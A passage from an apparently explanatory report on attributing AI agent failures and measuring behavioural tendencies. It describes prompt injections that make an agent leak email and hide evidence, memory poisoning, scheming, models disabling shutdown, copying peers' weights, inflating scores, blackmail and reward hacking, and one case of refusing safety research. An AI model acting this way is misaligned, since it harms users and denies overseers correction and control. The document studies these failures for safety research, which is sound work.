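| Doesn't forward | Forwards | Doesn't forward | The message's commands are enough, whatever the user asked for |
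| Doesn't forward | Doesn't forward | Doesn't forward | Forwarding needs both: the message works by seeming to be part of the task |
| Forwards | Doesn't forward | Doesn't forward | The task leads to forwarding without the commands |
| Forwards | Forwards | Doesn't forward | Either the task or the commands would be enough |
| Forwards | Forwards | Forwards | Neither matters: something else in the context, or a broad tendency of the model, is responsible |

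The third row points most clearly to the agent. The assistant forwards the report when it has a summary to write and a slow attachment reader, even without the stranger's instruction. But the same row would appear if the employee had asked the assistant to send the report to the conversion service. The experiment can't distinguish a shortcut the assistant chose from an instruction it followed, so the investigator has to read the user's request and the standing instructions.

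The fourth row also counts against the agent, because the message was enough to cause the forwarding but was not necessary for it. An investigator who looked only at the masked cells would see that cleaning the message stopped the forwarding and wrongly conclude that a filter would have prevented the incident.

Tests of real agents produce rates rather than a yes or no. With the task kept in place, agent A might forward the report in 60% of runs with the message intact and 2% with the injected content removed, which resembles the first two rows. Agent B might forward it in 35% and 30% of runs, respectively, which resembles the third or fourth row.

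AgentSentry's own masked cells differ from this ideal because they replace the user's task with a fixed question about whether the tool result contains text meant to control the agent and, if so, what that text would make the agent do. The cells therefore show what the planted text instructs the agent to do, but they don't show how the agent behaves without a task. The defence uses the answer to locate the commands, then removes them and leaves the rest of the text unchanged.

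The comparison closest to an attribution keeps the user's task in both cells:

S = p(action | task kept, text kept) − p(action | task kept, text cleaned)

This is the difference between p(with) and p(without) from the start of the report, except that the message is cleaned instead of missing. AgentSentry raises an immediate alarm if S is above zero and the masked cells show that the text contains a command whose action disappears after cleaning. It runs each cell only once, at temperature 0, so S can only be 0 or 1. A defence that must respond in seconds has little time for repeated runs, but an investigator should repeat each cell many times because agents vary from run to run even at temperature 0.

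In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, an injection causes only some of the actions that follow it. A user asks an agent to arrange a lunch. The description of a calendar entry contains planted instructions to read the user's unread email, send it to an outsider and hide the evidence. The agent reads this text early on, then looks up a contact and creates the lunch event. It still takes both actions when the calendar text is cleaned, so the injection didn't cause them. Next, the agent tries to open the unread email. It doesn't do this when the text is cleaned, and AgentSentry blocks the action.

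With the defence on, none of 949 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against any of the three models, which puts the true success rate for such attacks below about 0.4%. The defence also intervened in 2% to 5% of tasks that contained no attack. On a subset of 560 attacks, switching off the cleaning raised the success rate from zero to 22.5%, roughly the same as with no defence.

AgentSentry can raise an alarm even when the injection did not cause the pending action, because it also reacts to trends over three consecutive tool results. In a hotel-booking example, it raised an alarm when the agent was about to look up reviews, although the agent still chose that lookup once the injected content was removed. The alarm was justified, because the planted text would later have put an advertisement into the final answer. But someone who took the alarm as evidence of what caused the pending action would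 have wrongly blamed the injection for a harmless lookup.

### Planted text that surfaces later

Both tests work best when the planted text has just arrived. Zhang and colleagues built 96 longer workflows in which the text took effect after a delay, passed through stored memory, or arrived in pieces. AgentSentry missed 11 of these attacks and AttriGuard missed 71. AgentSentry did worse when the text took longer to take effect and was transferred more times first.

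Memory makes attribution particularly difficult because it can hide the attacker completely. Suppose that in March someone plants a note in the assistant's memory saying that all long reports go through the conversion service. The assistant then forwards a report in June, July and August. No stranger has written to the mailbox in those months, and cleaning that day's messages changes nothing. The four cells will show either the pattern that points to the agent or the one in which neither factor matters, and the assistant will seem to have a stable habit of leaking.

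Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of mistake in *The Misattribution Gap*. They set up three agents that shared a document store and together wrote reports for a company or hospital. The reports were not supposed to contain customer or patient identifiers. The researchers then added a document that resembled an official policy and encouraged the agents to include identifiers. They tried 70 such documents and ran the agents with and without each one.

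Adding the poisoned document raised the share of outputs containing an identifier by an average of 69 percentage points for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, across the 65 documents in the main analysis. For four other open models, the increase was between 51 and 64 points. Ahad and colleagues excluded the other five documents because gpt-oss-20b included the identifiers at the maximum rate even without those documents. A log of those cases would have contained a poisoned document and a violation, even though the document had made no difference.

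They then gave 64 failures to an attribution method from the Who&When benchmark, which attributed all of them to the model. They call the method "log-counterfactual", but it is a binary search through the log and doesn't re-run anything. It was designed to identify a responsible agent and step, so it may have had no natural way to attribute a failure to a document. The result shows what happens when an investigator uses such a tool on a poisoned memory, but it isn't strong evidence that the logs lacked the information needed to find the cause. In 59 of the 65 main cases, the agent's reasoning cited the planted document as its authority, so a careful reader could have found the document but not discovered that it was forged.

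Ahad and colleagues also prove that any series of logs from an agent with a poisoned memory could have come from a misaligned agent with a clean memory. They conclude that no audit of the model can tell the two apart, but this is only true of audits that just read logs. A misaligned model would break the rule even with a clean memory, and these models mostly didn't. Their own comparison with and without the document relies on this difference. Their counterfactual test of the memory found the responsible entry 87.5% of the time with no false alarms, while a method that inspected the entries' content found none of the responsible entries.

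Five models failed to a similar extent, so by the earlier definitions these failures look environment-induced, provided the failure rate without the document is tolerable. But all five models were fairly small, with 7 to 20 billion parameters. If stronger models would question the document, the failures are joint.

The mistake leads to the wrong repair. Ahad and colleagues imagine a company that retrains its model after each violation but leaves the document in the store, so the violations continue. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) cite the study in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of agents that update their own memory, tools or weights, and warn that operators may retrain a model when they need to quarantine its memory.

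A planted memory can also combine with something in the current run to cause a failure. *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) describes a team of agents answering a question about which drug to avoid in heart disease. A malicious member proposes a false correction. Without a planted record in memory, the other agents refute the correction from their own knowledge. With the record, one of them accepts it, even while acknowledging the fact that should have ruled it out. The comparison shows that the record was necessary in this case. To find out whether the false correction was also necessary, an investigator would need a run with the record but without the correction.

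Suspicious memories can also come from the model itself. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers prompted 11 leading models to act as if they were misaligned and checked whether the bad goals carried over into later sessions. Under the weaker of two prompts, the goals carried over in 18% of runs. When the researchers removed the memory tool, the agents wrote the goal to an ordinary file in 74% of sessions, and it still spread in 11% of runs. These rates don't apply to models without such prompts, but the experiment shows that deleting a note can stop a failure without ruling out the model as the source, as with the note the assistant wrote on Monday. The investigator should also start that model with an empty memory and see whether it writes something similar.

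An agent may act on a bad memory or piece of code that another agent wrote. *Origin Attribution for Unsafe Behavior in Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) points out that when agents adopt one another's code, one agent can run unsafe code that it copied from a second agent and that a third introduced.

*MemForm* (2026), a benchmark of poisoned memories, warns that finding a memory that matches the behaviour shows an association but doesn't isolate the memory's effect. *SEABench* (2026) compares agents that have learned from experience with copies that haven't, and attributes the extra failures to the learning process as a whole. It notes that attributing them to one memory would require a copy that differs only in that memory. For the email assistant, this means deleting the March note and keeping everything else it has learned since.

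### When the test gives the wrong answer

Some users delegate so much authority that the test has nothing to detect. In the earlier example of a to-do list that strangers can edit, the agent carries out a harmful item without any extra steering, so the resulting call counts as intent-supported. He and colleagues note that partial delegation weakens the test gradually. They consider the attribution correct in such cases, but say that a check that the file is authentic is missing.

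The test can miss a real cause if it cleans only one of several redundant injections, such as the two strangers' messages discussed earlier. AttriGuard avoids this by rewriting all the observations at once. AgentSentry cleans what the latest tool returned, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that attacker text elsewhere in the context can remain active. An investigator can clean everything untrusted and then restore the items one at a time. If restoring either message on its own brings the leak back, each was sufficient to cause it, though neither was necessary.

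Keeping the agent's earlier actions fixed creates a similar problem, because they include its written reasoning, which AttriGuard doesn't rewrite. If the agent wrote "next I will forward the report" after reading the stranger's message, that sentence stays in the replay and can cause the agent to forward the report again. In that case, the investigator should restart the agent from just before it first read the message. Restarting loses the step-by-step comparison, so the investigator has to compare failure rates over many runs. It also requires a faithful copy of the original state, for the reasons given in the previous section.

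Cleaning can also remove facts that the agent needs. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to send a form to the address in an email, and the cleaning removes the address along with a planted command. The assistant can no longer send the form, so the test will wrongly indicate that the injection caused a proper action. Rewriting loses useful information too. When He and colleagues made an agent work only from the rewritten text, it completed 54.4% of its tasks under attack, compared with 67.0% when the rewritten text was used only for the test.

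The opposite mistake is to leave a planted falsehood in place. Both defences remove commands but try to preserve factual statements, whether or not they are true. Zhang and colleagues tested AgentSentry against 19 working attacks designed to defeat it. The two that succeeded both presented a false recipient as an ordinary-looking fact. A forged notice that the conversion service belongs to the company would also survive cleaning. The assistant would still forward the report because of that false belief, but the test would attribute the action to the agent's own disposition.

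An investigator can catch this error by running the assistant on three versions of the mailbox: the original, one with the message's commands removed, and one with the whole message removed. If the leak rates are 40%, 5% and 5%, the commands raised the rate. If they are 40%, 40% and 5%, the assistant was acting on something the message claimed, and the next step is to check whether a careful reader would have believed it. If all three are 40%, the message did not affect the rate, and the investigator should look at the memory, the standing instructions and the assistant's own tendencies.

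## Measuring an agent's tendencies by varying its environment

When the email assistant leaks as often without the stranger's message as with it, the investigator has to look for a tendency in the assistant itself. Counting its leaks over many mailboxes helps, but doesn't show what the assistant responds to, and two agents with identical records can have different tendencies.

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) gives an early demonstration with two simple game-playing agents in a T-shaped maze with a reward at one end. The floor was sand whenever the reward was on the left and grass whenever it was on the right, and both agents found the reward about 99% of the time. The researchers then chose the reward's position independently of the floor. One agent still succeeded in 99.6% of runs, but the other dropped to about 50% because it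 had learned to follow the floor, which watching it in the original mazes could not have revealed.

In another maze, the agent saw a cue at the start of a corridor that showed which way to turn at the end. An agent with no internal memory still turned the right way about 98% of the time, because it walked along one wall or the other depending on the cue, and its position then served as a reminder. When the researchers pushed it to the opposite wall, it turned the right way in at most 11% of runs. The push did not affect an agent with a memory. The first agent's apparent memory depended on its surroundings, and only changing them revealed this.

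### What a single failure rate leaves open

The same problem arises with language models. In one test by Järviniemi and colleagues, a model reviews transcripts from copies of itself and recommends whether to go ahead with deployment. The transcripts include reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. Llama 3.3 70B recommended deployment anyway in 7,107 of 7,118 runs. This may not reflect a strong tendency to cover for its copies, because many of the tested models often failed to read all the transcripts and may never have seen the reward hacking.

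Low rates are just as hard to interpret. Suppose a newly trained model interferes with its own shutdown less often than older models do. It may be less inclined to preserve itself, or less inclined to interfere with any process that people have set up. These explanations predict different behaviour when a threat to the model doesn't look like a shutdown. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest comparing how often the model interferes when interference could change the outcome and when it couldn't.

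A high rate of a behaviour is especially weak evidence of an agent's disposition if the evaluator built the scenario to produce that behaviour, since careful design may be able to push a model into almost anything. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to teach apes language. They argue that the ape research failed because researchers were biased, lacked rigour and didn't settle in advance what would count as evidence. They ask researchers on scheming to rely less on anecdotes, include proper control conditions and state their theories more clearly.

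Changes in how often a behaviour occurs can help to choose between explanations for it. *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of work by Järviniemi and colleagues, gives the example of an AI that deletes messages that suggest restricting it. If clearer instructions stop the deletions, ambiguous instructions are a reasonable explanation. If the AI deletes more messages when its goals conflict with those of the people it works for, misalignment becomes more likely.

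### Twelve factors in eleven environments

Järviniemi and colleagues designed *Propensity Inference* partly in response to this criticism, and registered their questions and analysis in advance. They built 11 environments, some of them variations on the same scenario. Each gives a model a chance for unsanctioned behaviour, meaning action it takes by itself that violates norms or the intentions of the people it works for. In one environment, a workplace assistant picks out important messages for a chief executive and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the assistant. In another, a user asks the model to send an email opposing a computer chip purchase, and the model can fail to send it.

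Järviniemi and colleagues varied 12 factors within these environments. Six are strategic, meaning they affect whether unsanctioned behaviour would help the model achieve a goal. The choice of factors draws on the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with almost any goal have reason to pursue certain sub-goals, such as staying in operation. The other six factors don't change these incentives. The researchers say that the division between the two groups is a judgement call.

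| Factor | Type | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Goal instruction | Strategic | Whether the model's standing instructions give it a goal |
| Goal conflict | Strategic | Whether the company's aims clash with the model's goal |
| Threat | Strategic | Whether the model faces replacement, a milder threat or none |
| Oversight | Strategic | Whether a person will review the model's actions |
| Efficacy | Strategic | Whether the unsanctioned action would achieve its purpose |
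| Reasoning privacy | Strategic | What the instructions say about who can read the model's reasoning |
| Instruction on misalignment | Non-strategic | Anything from encouraging creativity to forbidding misaligned actions |
| Independence | Non-strategic | Whether to act alone or consult people |
| Reasoning instruction | Non-strategic | How to think about the task |
| Filler | Non-strategic | How much irrelevant material the environment contains |
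| Date | Non-strategic | When the scenario takes place |
| Reasoning tag | Non-strategic | The name of the tag that encloses the model's reasoning |

Each factor has between two and eight values, which makes about 7.4 million combinations, far too many to test one by one. Järviniemi and colleagues instead set every factor at random in each run, independently of the others. On average, the runs with a goal conflict match the runs without one in every other respect, so the researchers can measure the effects of all 12 factors from a single set of runs. A few factors didn't fit certain environments and stayed fixed there.

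The researchers collected 628,653 runs from 23 models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. A language model judged each run against a written description of the behaviour in question, and classed 21% of the runs as unsanctioned. That figure means little by itself, because the researchers built the environments to produce such behaviour and ran some combinations of model and environment far more often than others.

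### From failure rates to odds ratios

To separate the effects, Järviniemi and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a standard equation for predicting whether something will happen:

P(unsanctioned action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[b + c_1(F_1) + … + c_12(F_12)]))

Here b is a baseline for one model in one environment, and c_i(F_i) is the weight for the value of factor i in that run. The sum in square brackets is the natural logarithm of the odds, so adding a weight of c multiplies the odds by exp(c), which is the odds ratio.

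Suppose the email assistant leaks in 10% of runs when its instructions give it no goal. The odds of a leak are then 1 to 9. If adding a goal has an odds ratio of 1.5, the odds become 1.5 to 9, a leak rate of 1.5/10.5, or 14.3%. If a goal conflict multiplies the odds by another 1.5, they become 2.25 to 9, a leak rate of 20%. The same odds ratio of 1.5 would raise a leak rate of 50% to 60%. An odds ratio of 1.5 therefore means about 1.5 times as many failures only when failures are fairly rare.

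The equation assumes that each factor multiplies the odds by the same amount regardless of the other factors. It would poorly describe an assistant that leaks only when both its attachment reader is slow and it has the address of a conversion service. Järviniemi and colleagues tested a few interactions, including whether efficacy matters more when the model has a goal, and found nothing significant. They did not search further, partly because interactions are hard to measure precisely.

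To check how much the equation leaves out, they also ran the same configurations 30 times each for a few combinations of model and environment. This let them estimate how much of the variation came from the configuration rather than chance. An equation extended with details about each environment accounted for roughly half of the variation due to configuration on average, and the 12 factors alone often accounted for much less. So an evaluator who knew the value of every factor would still often be unable to predict what a model would do in a particular scenario.

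### Which changes mattered

The four factors with the largest effects were giving the model a goal, creating a goal conflict, telling the model not to do things people would disapprove of, and telling it either to act independently or to consult people. According to AISI, a goal or a goal conflict changed the rate of unsanctioned behaviour by a factor of roughly 1.5. These effects are modest compared with the earlier example of agent A, where the stranger's message multiplied the odds of a leak by about 74, but they are consistent. When a goal or goal conflict had a clear effect on a model in a particular environment, it increased unsanctioned behaviour 92% of the time. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as a sign of a general propensity rather than a quirk of particular models or scenarios.

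Threats had less consistent effects, and oversight and efficacy had weaker effects still. If a model suppressed a message to avoid being discontinued, it should do so less often when the chief executive would hear the news anyway. The small effect of efficacy is therefore some evidence that the models weren't strongly driven by the consequences of their actions. However, the researchers don't know whether the models understood when an action would fail. The cues about efficacy were also subtle, while the material about conflicts and threats often ran to several paragraphs.

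Irrelevant filler increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, decreased it in Meta's, had almost no effect on Google's and gave mixed results for OpenAI's. Tests in sparse scenarios could therefore give an evaluator the wrong idea of how different companies' models compare in a real, cluttered mailbox.

To compare the two groups of factors, Järviniemi and colleagues measured how much better the equation fitted the data when it included only the strategic factors (S), only the non-strategic factors (N), or both (T). They then calculated

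strategic share = (S − N + T) / 2T

If the strategic factors alone improved the fit by 60 units, the non-strategic factors alone by 50, and both together by 100, the strategic share would be (60 − 50 + 100)/200, or 55%. This is the Shapley value again, applied to the two groups of factors instead of the agent and the message. Across the 17 models with enough data, the strategic share averaged slightly over half, and for most models it was between 30% and 70%.

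AISI cautions that the split is somewhat arbitrary, because a different choice of factors might have produced a different result. The split also depends on how often each factor varied. A factor that rarely changes can't explain much of the variation, however strong its effect, and 89% of the runs included a goal instruction. Lewontin made the same objection to dividing up the causes of variation in a population. The split also differed greatly between the chip purchase and the assistant that selects messages, two environments the researchers considered rather similar. The effects of individual factors are more useful than the overall share, because they indicate which changes a model is likely to respond to.

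The importance of strategic factors showed no clear trend across four groups of models sorted by capability. More capable models seemed more sensitive to goal conflicts, but this result depends heavily on the chip-purchase environment. There, the Claude 4.5 models almost never took the unsanctioned action unless there was a goal conflict. When there was one, they often asked the user for clarification instead of sending the email. This counted as unsanctioned because the request was urgent, but checking before sending a contentious email may be sensible.

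Järviniemi and colleagues repeated the analysis without four environments, including the chip purchase, in which the behaviour could be interpreted as harmless. The effects of goals and goal conflicts shrank greatly for the more capable half of the models. Most other effects barely changed. The evidence that capable models are becoming more sensitive to goal conflicts is therefore weak.

AISI's summary says the results support the view that earlier one-off cases of bad behaviour partly reflect "genuine misalignment in these situations". The paper itself avoids calling the behaviour misaligned and says it offers no direct evidence on the deeper questions. That caution seems right, particularly because a stated goal is also an instruction. One prompt told the model to "actively support decisions that maximize business value", so a model that hesitates to help reopen a profitable deal may simply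 be following its instructions.

Some of the models also recognised the tests. Claude Opus 4.5 stated or considered that it was in a test in 30% of the transcripts the researchers checked. They couldn't determine whether this changed how often it misbehaved, but it is another reason to be careful about applying the results to ordinary use.

### Tuning a test until the model fails

In their first tests, Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour. They had to modify the environments to have something to study, and some environments took about a dozen attempts. Modifying environments in this way can lead to circular analysis, in which researchers use the same data both to choose what to study and to draw conclusions about it.

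*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives an example from neuroscience. Researchers find that a treatment has no overall effect on neurons' firing rate. They then divide the neurons by their firing rate before the treatment, and find that the slow ones have sped up. But some of those neurons were in the slow group only because they happened to be firing slowly when first measured, and they would probably have sped up without any treatment. A group chosen for its extreme results will usually be less extreme when measured again, an effect called regression to the mean.

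Järviniemi and colleagues describe how the same mistake can occur in tests of AI. An evaluator writes a scenario in which a model is threatened with discontinuation, and the model behaves well. The evaluator keeps adjusting the scenario until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat and finds that it misbehaves less. The mistake is to conclude from this that the model was trying to preserve itself. The evaluator chose the wording because it produced misbehaviour with the threat in place, so almost any change would be likely to reduce the misbehaviour.

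Some invented numbers show how large the error can be. Suppose a threat has no effect on average. With the threat, any given wording has a 5% chance of producing misbehaviour in 40% of runs, and otherwise produces none. Without the threat, the same chances apply independently. The evaluator tries wordings with the threat until one reaches 40%. Without the threat, that wording will produce misbehaviour in 2% of runs on average (5% of 40%), so the threat seems to raise the rate from 2% to 40%. If the evaluator had searched for a wording without the threat, adding the threat would have seemed to lower the rate by the same amount. Running each version thousands of times wouldn't help, because both rates are real and the error comes from how the evaluator chose the wording.

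To avoid this, Järviniemi and colleagues tested each modification on random combinations of the 12 factors and looked for changes that increased the average rate. They also picked the models for these trials at random so that the environments wouldn't be tailored to one model. For the email assistant, this means trying each new wording of the mailbox with both fast and slow attachment readers before measuring whether the reader's speed matters.

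The safeguard isn't perfect, because the combinations weren't evenly balanced. Three-quarters of the runs had a goal conflict, and three-quarters had some kind of threat, so the researchers got more feedback on how their changes worked under those conditions. This could make the rates without a conflict or threat look too low. The researchers acknowledge this but don't consider it a major limitation. Their safeguards also can't show that models behave the same way in ordinary work, because the researchers adjusted the final environments to produce unsanctioned behaviour.

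### Goals and pressure in SchemeArena

In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) also varied features of the environment separately, but in many more scenarios. They studied scheming, which they define as covertly pursuing misaligned goals. Each of the 400 scenarios has a harmless task that an agent can complete without scheming. To measure the agents' propensity to scheme, they added a long-term goal, pressure, both or neither. The pressure might be a warning that the agent's contract will end if it fails.

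| | No pressure | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| No long-term goal | Scheming in 22–32% of runs, depending on the model | 2 to 8 percentage points higher |
| Long-term goal | 74–81% | Little further increase |

Pressure alone often led agents to write about scheming without acting on it. As in the AISI study, stated goals affected behaviour more consistently than threats did.

The large effect of the goal may partly come from circular analysis. Ruan and colleagues tested candidate scenarios on four models, with a long-term goal and a light hint to pursue it, and kept only those in which at least one model schemed. Because the scenarios were selected for producing scheming when there was a goal, removing the goal would probably have reduced scheming somewhat anyway.

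This is unlikely to explain the whole effect, however, because two of the models in the main experiment, Qwen3-8B and o1, had no part in selecting the scenarios, yet their scheming rates rose by at least 42 points when they received a goal. More importantly, the increase is better evidence of how readily models adopt goals from their instructions than of goals they have without being told. In one scenario, for example, the agent's instructed goal is to "establish persistent access and create dependencies that ensure your continued deployment". An agent that does this covertly is behaving badly, but the idea came from its instructions.

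The runs without a goal are better evidence of what the agents do on their own initiative, but the 22–32% rate depends on the accuracy of an automated judge. In a comparison with human reviewers, the judge had 83.03% accuracy, 83.03% precision (the share of flagged runs that were scheming) and 100% recall (the share of scheming runs that it flagged). With perfect recall, accuracy and precision can be equal only if the judge made no mistakes or flagged every non-scheming run. It did make mistakes, so it must have flagged every non-scheming run in the comparison. That would happen if the reviewers saw only runs that the judge had already flagged. Whatever the reason, the comparison doesn't show how many non-scheming runs the judge would correctly leave unflagged, and false positives could account for a considerable part of the 22–32%.

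### Do goal-emphasising prompts explain self-preservation?

One sentence in a prompt can have a large effect in a particular scenario. In the blackmail experiment by Hopman and colleagues described earlier, telling the model to consider what the situation meant for its goals multiplied the odds of blackmail by about 28.

Järviniemi and colleagues included nearly the same sentence among their reasoning instructions. On average across many environments, these instructions weren't among the four most influential factors. An accurate measurement of a sentence's effect in one scenario can therefore be a poor predictor of its effect in others.

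In 2026, researchers disagreed about how far the wording of prompts explains models' apparent tendency to protect themselves. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind study from March 2026, which suggested that earlier cases of blackmail and other efforts to avoid shutdown came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of achieving a goal. Without such language, the risk of scheming or sabotage for self-preservation fell to almost nothing. The researchers also found that companies almost never use such language in their prompts.

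A few weeks later, a team led by the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song reported behaviour that seemed to need no such prompting. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) studied models whose assigned tasks would lead to another AI's shutdown. For example, a model might have to grade a second AI's work, knowing that a low score would end that AI's deployment. The instructions never asked the model to protect the other AI, known as the peer, and Song told Kahn that they did not emphasise the importance of the model's goals. The models learned about the peer from records of past work together.

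All the tested models protected their peers to some extent. They inflated scores, disabled shutdown mechanisms or copied the peer's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the records described a good working relationship. Protection was less common when the records described an uncooperative peer, but it still occurred.

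These results show that models can resist shutdown without goal-emphasising language, but this doesn't refute Google DeepMind's explanation of the earlier cases. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 1% of trials when no peer was present, which fits the finding that self-preservation almost disappears without such language. The rate rose to 31% when a peer was present. Either emphasising a goal or telling a model about a peer may therefore lead it to resist shutdown.

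*Peer Preservation in LLMs: A Replication and Deep Dive* (2026) retested five of the models and mostly confirmed that they protect cooperative peers more often. The size of the effect was less reliable. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When Potter and colleagues reran Gemini 3 Flash with their original setup, their results also differed from the ones they had published. The provider may have changed the model or the service in the meantime, so a measured tendency can go out of date even when the model's name stays the same.

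The replication also changed who would suffer from a bad assessment. In some runs, the model graded a human employee who would be fired for a low score, and it had the same history of working with the human as with the AI peer. Across four models, the rate of misconduct didn't differ significantly between human and AI peers. This counts against the idea that models are loyal to other AIs in particular. A tendency to protect any colleague from harm would explain the results better, though the experiment doesn't show what would cause such a tendency.

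Another experiment in the replication tested OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, at three stages of training. The combined rate of four kinds of misconduct hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.5% and then 15.1%. But the rate of copying the peer's weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, while the rate of behaving well only under monitoring rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. An evaluator who tracked only the copying would have wrongly concluded that training had removed most of the model's tendency to misbehave.

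Berkeley RDI, the centre behind the original study, goes further than its experiments justify when its *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) says that models can "spontaneously develop their own goals". Song told Kahn that her team doesn't know why the models behave this way, and the paper's possible explanations include role-playing, imitation of training data and an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training. Researchers could narrow these down by independently varying the goal-emphasising language, the presence of a peer and the recorded relationship in the same scenarios. They could also vary whether the model's interference would save the peer. If the model interfered just as often when it knew this wouldn't save the peer, a goal of keeping the peer running would be a poor explanation.

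## Telling a bad motive from confusion

Ambiguous or conflicting instructions in the environment can cause a failure even when nobody has planted anything. Suppose an email assistant's standing instructions forbid sending confidential files outside the company but also tell it to use "approved tools" for long documents. The assistant forwards a confidential finance report to an outside conversion service in the employee's contacts. The log could be the same whether the assistant took the service for an approved tool or knew that the rule applied and sent the report anyway to save time.

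*If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls a bad action misalignment if the AI system knew the action violated the user's intent and took it anyway, and a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it. This distinction matters for choosing a fix. If an agent deletes oversight code because it is confused about its task, the harness can prevent a repeat by asking a user to approve destructive commands, but an agent that intends to escape oversight will look for a way around that check.

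Knowing whether a failure came from a bad motive or from confusion isn't enough to classify it as environment-induced, dispositional or joint. If an agent mistakes the conversion service for an approved tool, the failure is environment-induced if most assistants would make the same mistake, and joint if comparable assistants wouldn't.

Some behaviour is hard to classify as either a bad motive or confusion. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview sometimes used overly aggressive methods that the user wouldn't endorse, apparently because it put finishing the task ahead of avoiding risks. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists this as a benign explanation. But a model that knows the user would object and goes ahead anyway meets the post's definition of misalignment, even if it only wants to finish the task. *Gram* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, describes a similar pattern in Gemini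 models. They misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs across 17 simulated scenarios that gave them an incentive for sabotage. The study attributes many of these cases to "overeagerness", which led to both excessive role-playing and excessive goal-seeking.

### Forming and testing a hypothesis

Model forensics is the investigation of why a model took a concerning action. Its developers first called it "model incrimination", and *Model Incrimination* sets out a two-step protocol for it. The investigator reads the model's chain of thought to form hypotheses about its motive, then tests them, mainly by editing the prompt or the environment and resampling. The chain of thought doesn't have to be accurate, because it is only a source of hypotheses to test. Nobody knows the true motive, so investigators judge a hypothesis by whether independent experiments agree on it.

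The paper applies the protocol in six environments where agents misbehave. It finds that Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from China, takes shortcuts because it tends to prefer actions that take less effort. It also finds that reward hacking is strategic in frontier models but not in weaker ones.

For the email assistant, an investigator would look for an edit for which the hypotheses predict different results. If the assistant forwards the report to save time, the leak rate should fall gradually as the attachment reader returns 20, 50 or 100 pages at once instead of ten. If it has mistaken the conversion service for an approved tool, the reader's speed should affect the leak rate less. Adding a sentence saying the service isn't approved is a weaker test, because it would correct a mistaken assistant but might also deter one that had been ignoring the rule.

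Investigations often turn up an innocent explanation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten, including the effect of the goal-emphasising instruction in the blackmail experiment by Hopman and colleagues. Three others are:

- Gemini 3 Pro broke an explicit instruction to use only a specified tool when that tool stopped working properly. It obeyed once the instructions covered what to do if the tool failed.
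- Claude 4.5 models selectively refused to help with some safety research, such as work on reducing self-preservation in AI. Anthropic investigated similar refusals by Claude Opus 4.6 and found that it may have taken the requests for attempts to trick it into misbehaving.
- Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt that would make an older model better at maths, and often copied in answers from the validation problems. When the harness made it write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this, it stopped.

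The post concludes from the third case that Kimi had shown poor judgement. That benign explanation is plausible, but a model that knew it was cheating might also stop if it had to report on itself every turn, so the experiment does not rule out deliberate cheating.

The protocol also depends on a chain of thought that people can read. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that even a monitor that correctly answered every yes-or-no question about a model's reasoning wouldn't be enough, because someone must first think of the right question.

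### Shutdown resistance

In July 2025, Palisade Research reported an experiment in which models solved a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, the model received a message that its computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When Palisade added an instruction to "allow yourself to be shut down", three OpenAI models, including o3, still sabotaged the mechanism in some runs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied every time.

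The models were told to finish the problems, but also to accept a shutdown that would stop them from finishing. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tested whether this conflict explained the resistance, which looks like self-preservation. In its version of the experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro requested tasks one at a time and had to submit all its answers at the end. The third task came with a warning that requesting the next one would shut the machine down. The table shows how often the model requested the next task straight away, over 1,000 runs of each variant.

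| Version of the test | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Instructions don't mention a shutdown | 7% |
| Instructions tell the model to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instructions also give shutdown priority over everything else | 100% |
| As above, and the shutdown will wipe and replace the model | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The measure is strict, since a model that looked at its files before complying counted as a failure. That probably explains why Gemini scored 84% here but complied every time in Palisade's test, which counted only successful sabotage. In the other 16% of runs, the model's reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. Google DeepMind concludes that ambiguous instructions caused the resistance. It doesn't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation, but considers this environment too noisy to detect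 one. Even 1,000 runs without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 0.3%.

Palisade had already tried to remove the ambiguity, with less success. It wrote four clearer versions of the instructions, one of which gave shutdown "priority over literally any other instruction". Resistance became less common, but OpenAI's reasoning models still often disabled the script. One of them, codex-mini, prevented shutdown in 47% of tests despite instructions to allow it even if the task was unfinished.

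Even in Google DeepMind's environment, Palisade's clearer prompts worked less well than Google DeepMind's own, which eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini over 500 runs. The difference therefore seems to lie partly in the wording. Google DeepMind's prompts also included an instruction to keep requesting tasks, because Gemini had sometimes made no tool call, treating this as the way to accept a shutdown. The rise from 84% to 100% therefore reflects two clarifications, one about priorities and the other about continuing to request tasks.

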